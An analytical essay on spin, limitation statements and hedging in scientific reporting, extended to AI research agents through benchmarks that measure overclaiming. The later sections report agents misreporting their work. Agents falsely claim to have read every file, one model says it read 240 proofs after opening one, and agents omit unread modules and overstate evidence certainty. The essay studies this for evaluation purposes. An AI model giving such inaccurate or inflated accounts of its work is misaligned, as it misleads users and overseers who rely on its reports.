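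The kinds of spin differed more. In seven registered trials, the authors acknowledged the failed primary outcome but still emphasised a benefit or some other significant result. None of the unregistered trials had this kind of spin. Won and colleagues did not test this difference. Fisher's exact test on the 44 spun conclusions gives a P value of about 0.03, which is weak support for a comparison chosen after seeing the data. A larger study could test whether registration leads some authors to disclose a failure without correcting the claim.

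Registration is more clearly linked to whether raters can detect spin at all. Authors named a primary outcome in 110 of the 135 registered trials but in only 59 of the 187 unregistered ones. Without a named primary outcome, a rater has no agreed result to compare with the conclusion.

Authors can also undermine the comparison by changing the primary outcome. Won and colleagues found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 25 of 64 trials registered in advance, and that 15 of the changes favoured significant results. In one insomnia trial, the researchers had registered both a severity score and several sleep measurements as primary outcomes. The sleep measurements were nonsignificant, and the published paper described them as secondary. Such a trial can appear successful, and a review that identifies failed trials by their published primary outcomes will then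 miss it.

Registration does not prevent spin either. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) examined only registered allergy and immunology trials with nonsignificant results, and found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts.

Journals also ask authors to follow CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that dates from 1996. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and now requires authors to report any outcomes or analyses they did not plan in advance, and to say where readers can find the statistical analysis plan. A companion paper by the same group, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), warns against spin by name and tells authors not to report only the significant secondary outcomes or subgroups in an abstract.

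The version of the back-pain abstract that leaves out the failure would violate these rules, because under CONSORT every abstract should report the primary result and its precision. The rules are less exact about the version that discloses the failure but keeps the claim. The CONSORT checklist includes an interpretation "consistent with results" and, as a separate item, the trial's limitations, but it doesn't require authors to revise the interpretation in light of those limitations. The checklist for abstracts doesn't include limitations.

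There is some evidence that CONSORT makes trial reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had fuller reporting on 25 of 27 items, though they note this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the improvement. A complete report can still have an unsupported conclusion, and Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality. It is too early to know whether the 2025 version reduces spin. Singstock and colleagues finished their search in March 2025, a month before that version appeared.

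Peer review has not reliably prevented spin either. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which peer reviewers missed the spin in nearly 80% of the papers, and 15% of reviewers asked the authors to add spin.

### Disagreement between raters

Two raters can read the same conclusion differently. Reviews usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

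κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Khan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for spin in the abstract's conclusion, on a scale where 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means that they always agree. About half of the conclusions contained spin, so two raters guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.73 then means that the raters agreed on about 87% of the 93 conclusions and disagreed on 12 or 13. At the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.41, they would have disagreed on about 27. The raters settled their differences by discussion or with a third author, so the published prevalence depends on a fair number of cases decided that way.

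Raters find it hard to judge whether a conclusion accounts for a disclosed flaw, which is the judgement that matters most here. In *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021) tested a draft list of criteria on five papers before rating 87. One criterion was whether the conclusion took a high risk of bias into account, which is close to whether the trial's authors had corrected for a known flaw. The researchers dropped it because they could not assess it objectively. They also dropped a criterion on whether authors had assessed such risks adequately, because papers that discussed their limitations badly scored better than papers that did not discuss them. The final list only covered whether a paper discussed its limitations at all.

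### Is it spin or interpretation?

Some of what raters count as spin looks like reasonable interpretation. Velde and colleagues counted any use of "trend" or "marginally significant", yet a result with a P value of 0.06 is almost as strong as one with 0.04. The likelihood ratio from the grader's test shows how widely nonsignificant results can vary in strength. If the estimated effect is roughly normally distributed and lies z standard errors from zero, the data are exp(z²/2) times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under no effect. This ratio is about 6 for a P value of 0.06 and about 1.6 for the back-pain trial. Both ratios overstate the evidence for the treatment because they use whichever effect fits the data best.

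A nonsignificant result can therefore leave a claim with moderate support or almost none. An author whose P value is 0.06 can fairly write that the treatment may help but that the data are also compatible with no effect. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* similarly notes that a confidence interval often "does not rule out an important clinical difference". A rater who marks such a sentence as spin because it contains the word "trend" is objecting to an accurate hedge. But the back-pain trial does not support the claim that the course reduced pain more than a leaflet would.

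The primary outcome may also matter less to patients than a secondary one. Won and colleagues give the example of a trial of acupuncture for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that can prevent ovulation. The primary outcome, the pulsing of a hormone, did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial's authors highlighted that women in the acupuncture group ovulated more often, which is surely closer to what the patients wanted. Won and colleagues classed this emphasis as spin.

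The argument for their decision is that a researcher who chooses the headline outcome after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good, even if the treatment doesn't work. Researchers who think ovulation matters more can make it the primary outcome in the next trial and, until then, report the current ovulation finding as one that needs confirming.

A harder case is when authors blame a trial's design for its failed result. Singstock and colleagues counted this as spin in five myeloma trials. In one, the P value for the primary outcome was 0.477, and the authors pointed to immature survival data and differences between the groups at the start, but still described the treatment as an important option. These limitations may well have been real, and readers should know that a poorly designed trial can miss a benefit. But such a flaw only weakens the inference that the treatment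 doesn't work, and is not evidence that it does. Authors can use a true limitation statement to keep a claim that their own results don't support.

### From trials to agents

Readers can check an agent's report as they would a trial, by comparing the conclusion with the result that bears on the question. The spin strategies used in trials also have close counterparts in agents' reports. An agent can lead with the one dataset on which its method won, report an improvement over its own earlier version instead of over the baseline, or say that its method "matches" a competitor after a test too small to detect a difference. Agents repeat the mistake of the pilot trials when they run a quick, small experiment and then announce that a method is better.

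The idea of a primary outcome is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent may be asked whether one model beats another without being told which measure or data to use, or how large a difference would count. Its work then resembles the unregistered acupuncture trials, most of which named no primary outcome. An evaluator can reduce the problem by having the agent write down its main comparison before the first run. The trace will show when the agent did so and whether it later changed the plan. Even without a plan, the trace lists analyses the agent ran but did not report, which a trial registry cannot do. However, the trace cannot show which result the agent would have treated as decisive if the numbers had come out differently.

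Where no plan exists, raters can instead use the general definition of spin as reporting that makes results look better than they are, as Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) did in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*. This definition applies to any study with results, but it leaves more to the rater's judgement.

Both definitions take the reported result as given, which limits their use for agents. The load-forecasting agent's headline figure was the result it obtained, so a rater comparing the abstract with the results section would have found no spin. To find the fault, the rater would have had to ask whether the experiment could support any comparison.

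If a rater treated the broken network as equivalent to a failed primary outcome, the agent's unqualified abstract would probably rate as high spin. The rating depends on the wording of the conclusion, so the agent's admission in a review at the end of the file would not count. Moving that admission into the abstract would reduce the rating to low, even if the agent still claimed that the simple model had won.

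## Limitation sections and hedging in scientific papers

Most research papers don't name a primary outcome against which a reader can check the conclusion, so readers depend more on the weaknesses the authors disclose, usually near the end, and on how cautiously the authors word their claims. Surveys of journals suggest that authors often state a limitation without adjusting the conclusion, and that they word claims cautiously for several reasons besides doubt.

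### What a limitation statement should do

A useful limitation statement names the weakness, explains which way and how far it could have moved the result, and says how the conclusion changes as a result. In *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012) ask authors to use the discussion section to explain the direction and size of any bias, to name the one or two main limitations in the abstract, and to draw a conclusion that reflects how serious those limitations are.

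The direction of a bias matters because two weaknesses that sound equally bad can have opposite effects. Puhan and colleagues mention a study that correctly identifies 80% of the people exposed to a risk and 90% of those who were not. Suppose that half of 1,000 people were exposed to a chemical, and that 20% of the exposed and 10% of the others fall ill, so the exposed have twice the risk. The study will label 450 people as exposed, 50 of them wrongly, and 85 of the 450 (18.9%) will fall ill. Of the 550 people it labels as unexposed, 65 (11.8%) will fall ill. The study will therefore report a risk ratio of 1.6 when the true figure is 2. If the labelling mistakes are equally common among sick and healthy people, the researchers can keep their claim that exposed people fall ill more often, and add that the true ratio is probably higher.

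Now suppose the exposed people are also older, and older people fall ill more often. The study will then overstate the effect of the chemical, and may show an effect where there is none. If the authors write only "we measured exposure imperfectly and did not adjust for age", readers have to work this out themselves, although the authors are usually better placed to do it. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, complain that authors too often use generic descriptions of this kind.

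Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, shows how to rewrite a limitations paragraph so that it limits the claim. The example is an invented study that compares areas instead of people. The original paragraph says that the study "does not identify individual-level mechanisms" and calls for future research. The revised paragraph explains that data on areas can show where people fail to take part in something, which is enough for the study's claim about geographic concentration, but cannot show why any individual stays away. It then names the data that could show why.

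The rewrite works only because the paper's claim is about places. If the claim were that poverty discourages individuals from taking part, the same limitation would undercut it. Rudkin accepts this, and adds that future work cannot make up for missing evidence that a study's central claim needs, so either the design or the claim must change.

### How often authors state limitations and change their conclusions

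In *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (2007), Ioannidis searched the first 50 articles that each of eight leading journals published in 2005, 400 in total. According to the Embassy of Good Science's *Insufficiently reported study flaws and limitations*, the search terms were "limitation", "caveat" and "caution". Only 67 articles (17%) used such a word about their own work, and only four used "limitation" in the abstract. None described a limitation that materially affected its conclusions. By contrast, 289 articles (72%) contained "important" or a related word.

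A keyword search misses many limitation statements. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a plan for a new survey, lists ten forms these statements can take, including paragraphs that discuss "bias" or give reasons for caution without mentioning limitations.

ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, therefore used human readers. They took ten papers published in 2007 from each of 30 medical journals, and two reviewers assessed each paper independently. Of the 300 papers, 219 (73%) acknowledged at least one limitation, with a median of three, but only 16 (5%) did so in the abstract. (Puhan and colleagues discuss the same 300 papers, so their commentary is not a second survey.)

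The reviewers also found that in 183 of the 219 papers (84%), the authors had not tempered their conclusions because of the limitations. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring disclosure without correction, but it probably overstates the problem. Some limitations are too small to matter, some make the reported effect too low, as in the chemical example, and some authors may have worded their conclusions modestly from the start. Ter Riet and colleagues did not judge whether each limitation called for a change, but they give two hypothetical cases that show how much limitations vary. In one, a laboratory refrigerates 29 of 1,000 blood samples slightly late, which is hardly worth reporting. In the other, researchers discover after a trial that their drug contained only 10% of the intended active ingredient, so they can say little about the intended dose.

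The odds that a paper acknowledged a limitation were 2.3 times as high in general medical journals as in specialty journals, and the odds that it did so in the abstract were 3.6 times as high. Despite this difference in disclosure, the odds that authors tempered their conclusions were almost the same (odds ratio 0.98). The confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.33, however, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in either direction.

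Peer review also seems to add limitations without adding much caution. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare 446 reports of randomised trials as submitted and as published. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that had no such sentences, 63 gained at least one. But the average hedging score, which weights each hedge by its strength and adjusts for length, rose only from 7.07 to 7.30.

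Keserlioglu and colleagues examined the two papers whose scores had changed most and found that reviewers had asked authors both to tone claims down and to be less speculative. Such requests could cancel out in the average. The software also scored whole discussion sections instead of the main claims, and an author can narrow a claim without adding a hedge. The study therefore shows that limitations became more common, but not whether conclusions stayed the same.

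Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire (2023), in *What Limitations Are Reported in Short Articles in Social and Personality Psychology?*, classified 831 limitations from 440 articles that one journal published between 2010 and 2020. Articles with a separate limitations section reported an average of 2.6 limitations, compared with 1.2 in the rest. The section may prompt authors to think of more limitations, or authors with more to report may be more likely to include one.

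The most common limitations in that sample concerned external validity, or whether a result holds for other people and settings. The least common concerned statistical conclusion validity, or whether the data support the claimed relationship at all. Yet psychologists were arguing intensely about statistical problems in those years, after many published findings had failed to replicate. Authors therefore most often admitted weaknesses that usually limit how widely a conclusion applies and seldom threaten the main finding, as a serious statistical weakness can. Clarke and colleagues classified limitations by type, so their results don't show whether any limitation changed a conclusion.

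### What a hedge can mean

In the 1990s, the linguist Ken Hyland studied research articles and found that authors hedge for several reasons, even when they have few doubts. Some hedges make a statement accurate, as when a biologist writes that a protein "may" bind to a receptor because the experiment leaves the matter open. Others protect the writer, since a mistaken claim does less damage to its author if it was introduced with "these data suggest" than with "we have shown". Hedges can also be polite. An author who writes that an earlier explanation "might need some revision" may be certain that it is false, but leaves its defenders room to respond.

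A single hedge can express uncertainty, protect the authors, show politeness and follow the habits of their field. Puhan and colleagues, drawing on Hyland, note that hedging can set an appropriate tone but can also let authors express an opinion that the facts don't fully support. The number of hedges in a paper therefore reflects more than the authors' uncertainty.

ter Riet and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored hedging in 284 of their papers. Their software gave each hedge a weight from 1 to 5 and divided the total by the paper's length. Studies with industry support scored 2.66 per 100 words and the others 3.54. After adjustment for design, quality, sample size, P value and journal, the difference was 0.53, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.00. That fits the suspicion that industry-supported authors overstate their results. But papers in the *Annals of Family Medicine*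 scored 1.92 points higher than papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* after the same adjustment, a gap more than three times as large. A reader who compared two papers' scores without knowing the journals could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in confidence.

A hedge doesn't supply missing evidence. Rudkin gives the example of an observational study, in which researchers record who took part in a programme instead of assigning people to it at random. If the study can't separate the programme's effect from differences between the people who joined and those who didn't, "the programme may have reduced absence" is no better supported than "the programme reduced absence". The author has to claim instead that people in the programme were absent less often.

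### Does wording predict replication?

If authors hedge when they privately doubt a result, their wording might help predict whether the result will hold up. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 299 studies, mostly in psychology, that other researchers had tried to replicate. The replication succeeded in 42% of cases, which usually meant finding a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

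The researchers trained models on about 80% of the studies and tested them on the rest, using 10,000 random splits. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen study that replicated above one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. A model that used only facts about the study, such as its topic, sample size, P value and authors, scored 0.696. Adding the text that described the study raised this only slightly, to 0.725, and the combined model did better in 70% of the splits. Adding the text of the abstract, the part of a paper that people read most, brought no improvement.

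Herzenstein and colleagues also used dictionaries that sort words into categories to see which kinds of words distinguished studies that replicated from those that didn't. Words in the "certainty" category were more common in studies that replicated, with a coefficient of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.15. The standard errors for different categories are similar, which suggests that the researchers put all the word frequencies on a common scale. If so, a study one standard deviation above average in certainty words would have about a 49% chance of replicating instead of 42%. Words in the "future" category, which includes "may" and "might", were more common in studies that failed, but this result fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

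The researchers suggest that authors' word choices reflect hunches about their own studies. That would make hedges somewhat informative, but the evidence for it is weak. The most common certainty words in these papers were "all", "positive", "completed", "total" and "accuracy", which authors can use to describe a procedure or a scale without expressing confidence. The "future" category also contains "will" and "predicted", so it is a poor measure of hedging. The software has a category for tentative words, but it is not among the predictors the researchers report. They dropped some categories before the analysis, so they may not have tested it.

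Chance could also explain some of these patterns. The software has 92 overlapping categories, so four or five would be expected to pass the 5% threshold even if none were related to replication. When the researchers tested the categories one at a time, six of those in the published tables passed, including words about anxiety and touch. The explanation in terms of confidence depends on these tests, although the overall gain in prediction does not.

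Differences between journals are another possible explanation. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* examines an earlier text-based model and warns that each journal's style and restrictions can influence such predictions. The model's estimates correlated with features that have no obvious connection to replicability, such as the number of nouns. Herzenstein and colleagues adjusted for discipline, keywords and many other features, but they don't list the journal among their controls. Models can also do well without using text. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) reached an AUC of 0.77 from statistical and other details of the studies, though on a different set of replications.

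Replication is also an imperfect test of whether a conclusion was warranted. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, point out that a verdict of success or failure assumes an exact repetition of the original experiment, which is rarely possible. Even an exact repetition with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect has a one-in-five chance of missing it. And a finding can replicate even if the paper's explanation of it is wrong, as with the particle-physics agents.

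### Cautious findings and confident advice

Authors can also hedge a finding and then recommend something that makes sense only if the unhedged version is true. Suppose a study of schoolchildren concludes, "Breakfast was associated with higher test scores. Schools should provide breakfast to raise attainment." The first sentence could be true just because richer families are more likely to serve breakfast, but the recommendation assumes that breakfast itself improves the scores.

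Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, measured the mismatch between how causally articles worded their main finding and how causally they framed their recommendations. They studied 1,170 articles published from 2010 to 2019, 65 from each of 18 prominent health journals. For each article, two reviewers independently found the main sentence linking an exposure to an outcome and rated how strongly it implied cause and effect. They then rated how far any recommendation depended on a causal relationship, and a third reviewer made the final assessment.

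In 44.5% of articles the recommendation implied a stronger causal claim than the linking sentence did, and in 40.3% the two matched. The reviewers rated only 13.8% of the linking sentences in abstracts as having no causal implication, even though "associate" was the most common linking word. They also disagreed about individual words, and more than half thought "association" itself carried some causal implication.

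These ratings concern consistency, so they don't show that 44.5% of the recommendations were wrong. A well-designed observational study can provide good evidence of cause and effect, and its authors may have written "associated with" only because journal policy required it. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles on risk factors, reports that *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* forbids it in observational studies. Some authors under such rules still discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which implies that the factors are causes.

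The inconsistency can also appear within the description of the findings. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) examined papers that *The BMJ* published in 2018. *Watch your language*, a later study of veterinary research, reports that 48% of the 60 papers examined used causal language throughout, 32% avoided it throughout and 20% switched between the two.

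Haber and colleagues conclude that editors should press authors to make clear what question they are asking and whether the study can answer it, rather than police their wording. A grader could do the same by applying the test for undercutting limitations to both the finding and the recommendation. If the breakfast study can't separate the effect of breakfast from that of family income, it still supports the association but not the advice based on it.

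### Proposals that tie the claim to the limitation

Several reformers want limitations to affect what authors claim. Hoekstra and Vazire argue in *Aspiring to greater intellectual humility in science* (2021) that scientists should own the limitations of their work, but that current research practice gives them little incentive to. According to the summary in *Psychologists suggest more humility is needed* (2021), they advise against presenting a result as definitive in the discussion section when the experiment only suggests it.

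In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that papers include a statement of constraints on generality, which identifies the people, materials and situations to which the authors expect a finding to apply, and explains why. The statement exposes authors to refutation, because if they claim that an effect holds for adults generally, they cannot dismiss a failed replication on the grounds that its participants were not students. *Psychological Science*'s *Submission Guidelines* cite the proposal and require authors to be frank about limits on precision and generality. Such a statement works well for limitations on where a finding applies, which psychologists already report more than any other kind, but it is less help with a flaw that leaves no valid finding to generalise.

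A system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) covers both kinds. Reviewers use it to rate how certain a body of medical evidence is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as a risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, or participants who differ from the patients in question. GRADE guidance then matches the wording of the finding to the rating. Applied to the breathing course for back pain, it would give sentences like these:

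| Certainty of the evidence | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|
| High | The breathing course reduces pain. |
| Moderate | The breathing course probably reduces pain. |
| Low | The breathing course may reduce pain. |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the breathing course on pain. |

Under GRADE, a serious limitation lowers the rating, which changes the wording of the conclusion. "May" therefore has one meaning, whereas in an ordinary paper it could express doubt, self-protection or politeness. The wording in the last row makes no claim about the direction of the effect, so a flaw that removes the support for a conclusion also removes the conclusion. The ratings still depend on judgement, and reviewers can disagree about how far to lower one. Unlike in an individual paper, the people rating the evidence usually did not produce it, which is an advantage.

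*The risk of normative bias in reporting empirical research* suggests that editors and reviewers assess how badly a hurried reader could be misled, and move the most serious limitations into the abstract or even the title. This would help people who read no further. But authors could comply by adding a sentence to the abstract and leaving its conclusion unchanged, as in the trial reports that admit a failed primary outcome and still recommend the treatment.

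Little evidence shows that such measures improve conclusions. Rudkin acknowledges having no evidence that the proposed revision rules lead to better papers. Data on peer review and general medical journals suggest that outside pressure can lead authors to state more limitations, which is easier than getting them to give up a claim.

### Whether candour costs authors

Authors may leave out serious limitations because they fear rejection. Puhan and colleagues suspect that many believe that disclosing more than a certain amount lowers a paper's chance of acceptance, perhaps to zero. In a survey cited by Keserlioglu and colleagues, Richard Horton questioned authors from ten *Lancet* papers, who often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out. Ioannidis checked the instructions and policies of 25 top-cited journals and found that only one encouraged authors to discuss limitations.

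It is less clear that journals actually punish candour. Of the manuscripts that Keserlioglu and colleagues studied, 244 already mentioned a limitation when submitted, and only eight of those had lost every mention by publication. But all of these manuscripts were published, so the sample excludes any that editors rejected for being too frank. Outside journals, candour may even help. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, found that people who saw scientists as more intellectually humble also trusted them more. Editors choosing papers may react differently.

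If authors hide their worst flaws, a paper that admits a serious weakness may be no worse than one that lists only minor ones. The agents in AutoResearchEval had different incentives, since they were told to criticize their own work and no editor could reject the report for it. That may be why the load-forecasting agent described its flaw more bluntly than most human authors would.

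## Whether caveats predict that a conclusion is sound

A frank limitation statement could make a reader trust the conclusion more, because the author seems careful, or less, because the work has a known weakness. The right reaction depends on how often faulty conclusions come with such statements compared with sound ones. Doctors can interpret a medical test in the same way, by comparing how often a result occurs in people with and without the disease.

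### A caveat as a diagnostic test

Treat an unwarranted conclusion as the disease and a caveat as a positive test result. Sensitivity is the share of faulty conclusions that come with a caveat, and specificity is the share of sound conclusions that come without one. Neither number means much alone, because an agent that attached a caveat to everything would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Likelihood ratios combine them:

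likelihood ratio of a caveat = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of no caveat = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

These ratios work like the one in the grader's test, but here the evidence is the caveat and the hypothesis is that the conclusion is faulty. A caveat should lower a reader's trust in the conclusion if its ratio is above 1 and raise it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the reader can ignore the caveat.

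Multiplying a caveat's likelihood ratio by the overall odds of a fault gives the odds that a conclusion with that caveat is faulty. If half of an agent's conclusions are faulty, the overall odds are 1:1, and a caveat with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3:1, or a 75% chance. If only one conclusion in ten is faulty, the same caveat raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25% chance. Each percentage is a positive predictive value, meaning the share of conclusions with a caveat that are faulty. It depends on how often the agent is wrong, so a predictive value from hard tasks doesn't carry over to easy ones.

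### Careful authors and bad work

Two selection effects push the ratio in opposite directions. Careful authors look harder for weaknesses and report more of what they find, which makes caveats more common in reports with sound conclusions. But worse work has more weaknesses to report. The two effects can cancel exactly, as in these invented figures for 200 reports.

| | Faulty conclusions with a caveat | Sound conclusions with a caveat | Likelihood ratio of a caveat |
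|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reports by careful authors | 9 of 10 (90%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 1.3 |
| 100 reports by careless authors | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2.0 |
| All 200 reports | 25 of 50 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 1.0 |

Within each group, a conclusion is more likely to be unsound if the report includes a caveat. But a reader who doesn't know which group the author belongs to learns nothing from the caveat about whether the conclusion is sound. Someone who uses the same agent every day can compare a report's caveats with the ones that agent usually writes. When a reader compares different agents, differences in their caveats reflect both their habits and the quality of their work.

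### Judging conclusions without the caveats

To calculate a ratio, someone has to decide which conclusions are faulty without relying on the caveats. Otherwise, flaws that agents disclose will be easier to find than flaws they don't, and caveats will seem to predict faults better than they do. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. It would affect any ratio based on AutoResearchEval, because the LLM judge reads traces that include the agent's review of its own work. Fei and colleagues can therefore show that agents often leave disclosed flaws uncorrected, but not that conclusions with caveats are more likely to be faulty.

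One independent standard is a conclusion that experts have already reached. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. In these reviews, experts gather and weigh the studies on a medical question. An agent receives the question, searches the web and writes a paragraph-long conclusion. In the strictest setting, a filter blocks Cochrane reviews and search results that postdate the review, so that the agent can't copy the answer.

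Software then splits the agent's paragraph and the experts' conclusion into single facts, and an LLM judge compares them. Suppose an agent states 20 facts, of which 9 agree with the review, 1 contradicts it and 10 do neither. Its precision is the share that agree multiplied by the share that don't contradict, which is 0.45 × 0.95, or 0.43. If the paragraph covers 3 of the experts' 10 facts, its recall is 0.30. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.35.

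The best agent in the original tests, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, averaged 0.337 on 268 reviews. In a September 2026 round with 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 in the same software.

A low score doesn't prove that a conclusion is unwarranted, because an agent loses precision when it states a true fact that the review doesn't mention. The two doctors who tested the grading also agreed with each other on only 69% of the precision labels. Contradictions are a clearer sign of a fault, and 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contained at least one.

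SciConBench also shows why counting caveats can fail. Jung and colleagues asked three consumer products, Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, to discuss the limitations and uncertainty of the evidence. Between 51% and 59% of the products' conclusions still contradicted the review on at least one point. If every answer discusses limitations because the user asked, the presence of caveats has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and therefore a likelihood ratio of 1 as a test of whether a conclusion is sound.

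The caveats can also be wrong. Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions closely and found that agents both understated and overstated the strength of evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents cardiovascular disease, although the experts had rated the certainty low to very low. In 18 of 20 agent logs, the agent made a mistake while combining the evidence, sometimes turning a "very uncertain" finding into a claim that a treatment works.

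*FIRE-Bench* (2026) similarly compares agents' conclusions with human researchers' findings. Its categories of error include the "alternative conclusion", which differs from the published finding but is plausible given the agent's different approach. Such a conclusion might be warranted even though it is counted as an error.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing a conclusion with the agent's own sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions, with any qualifications attached, from reports by seven research systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then rated the overstatement from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as material. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its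 conclusions on each of four sets of questions, and Gemini Deep Research overstated between 85% and 93%.

A limitation elsewhere in the report should not affect this rating, so the method would suit a test of caveats. The results also contain a pattern like the one in the invented table. Systems that wrote longer claims overstated more (a rank correlation of 0.43), but within a single system, claim length made almost no difference (0.02).

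### Planted defects in OverclaimBench

Evaluators can be most certain of a fault when they planted it themselves. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) planted faults in OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
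|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the settings of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next stretch of work | 519 | 3 |

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the top three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each collection fit in the context window of every proprietary model, and the researchers prompted agents to report how they had scoped their review.

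Software checked the trace to see which files the agent had seen. It counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Under this lenient rule, agents still missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge then compared each of these runs with what the agent told the user. Agents admitted the gap in 152 runs, didn't mention it in 213 and explicitly claimed to have read everything in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the last two groups misleading, and these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

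In one extreme false claim, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but left out that it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 honestly reported how many proofs it had read line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

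The researchers applied the judge eight times to every incomplete run, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed complete coverage or only failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the number of admissions. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

### The likelihood ratio of an admission

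Smyth and colleagues also recorded whether each report identified each planted defect. They had listed the defects before running any agents, so the list did not depend on what the agents disclosed. The likelihood ratios below were calculated from the paper's counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Kind of run | Planted defects missed | Share missed | Likelihood ratio for a missed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
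| Agent admitted partial coverage | 367 of 478 | 76.8% | 3.3 |
| Agent did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 | 42.0% | 0.73 |
| Agent falsely claimed complete coverage | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% | 1.4 |
| Agent covered every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% | 0.48 |

Overall, agents missed 1,702 defects and reported 1,718. Admissions accompanied 367 of the missed defects (a sensitivity of 21.6%) and 111 of the reported ones (6.5%, so a specificity of 93.5%). The likelihood ratio for a miss is therefore about 3.3 (21.6 / 6.5) when there is an admission and about 0.84 (78.4 / 93.5) when there is none.

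A reader who is 50% confident that the agent missed a particular defect should become 77% confident on seeing an admission, but drop only to 46% without one. The absence of an admission provides little reassurance because admissions accompanied only about one in five of the missed defects. The reader could learn more by checking the trace. Agents that falsely claimed complete coverage missed 1.8 times as large a share of the defects as agents that covered every file, but a reader may be unable to tell the two groups apart from the report alone.

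The ratio of 3.3 is partly due to the inclusion of complete reviews, in which agents had no gap to admit. Among incomplete runs alone, the ratio for an admission falls to about 2.4.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the rest. The counts pool all five tasks, and agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the planted errors were also generally harder to detect. Suppose that 120 of the 152 admissions came from the proof review, and that agents missed 89% of the errors there and 39% of the defects elsewhere, whether or not they admitted a gap. These invented figures would produce almost exactly the 367 missed defects in the table, even though admitting a gap would not predict a miss within any one task. A separate ratio for each task would show how much of the effect is real. The 3,420 checks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks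 would, because most runs contribute three or four of them.

Caveats could plausibly predict missed defects, because an agent that skipped files probably missed any defects in them. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they had not. But the admitted gap did not always cause the misses. In one review of the payments service, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had only searched about 120 files for particular problems. It had read all four files with planted defects in full and still missed two of the defects.

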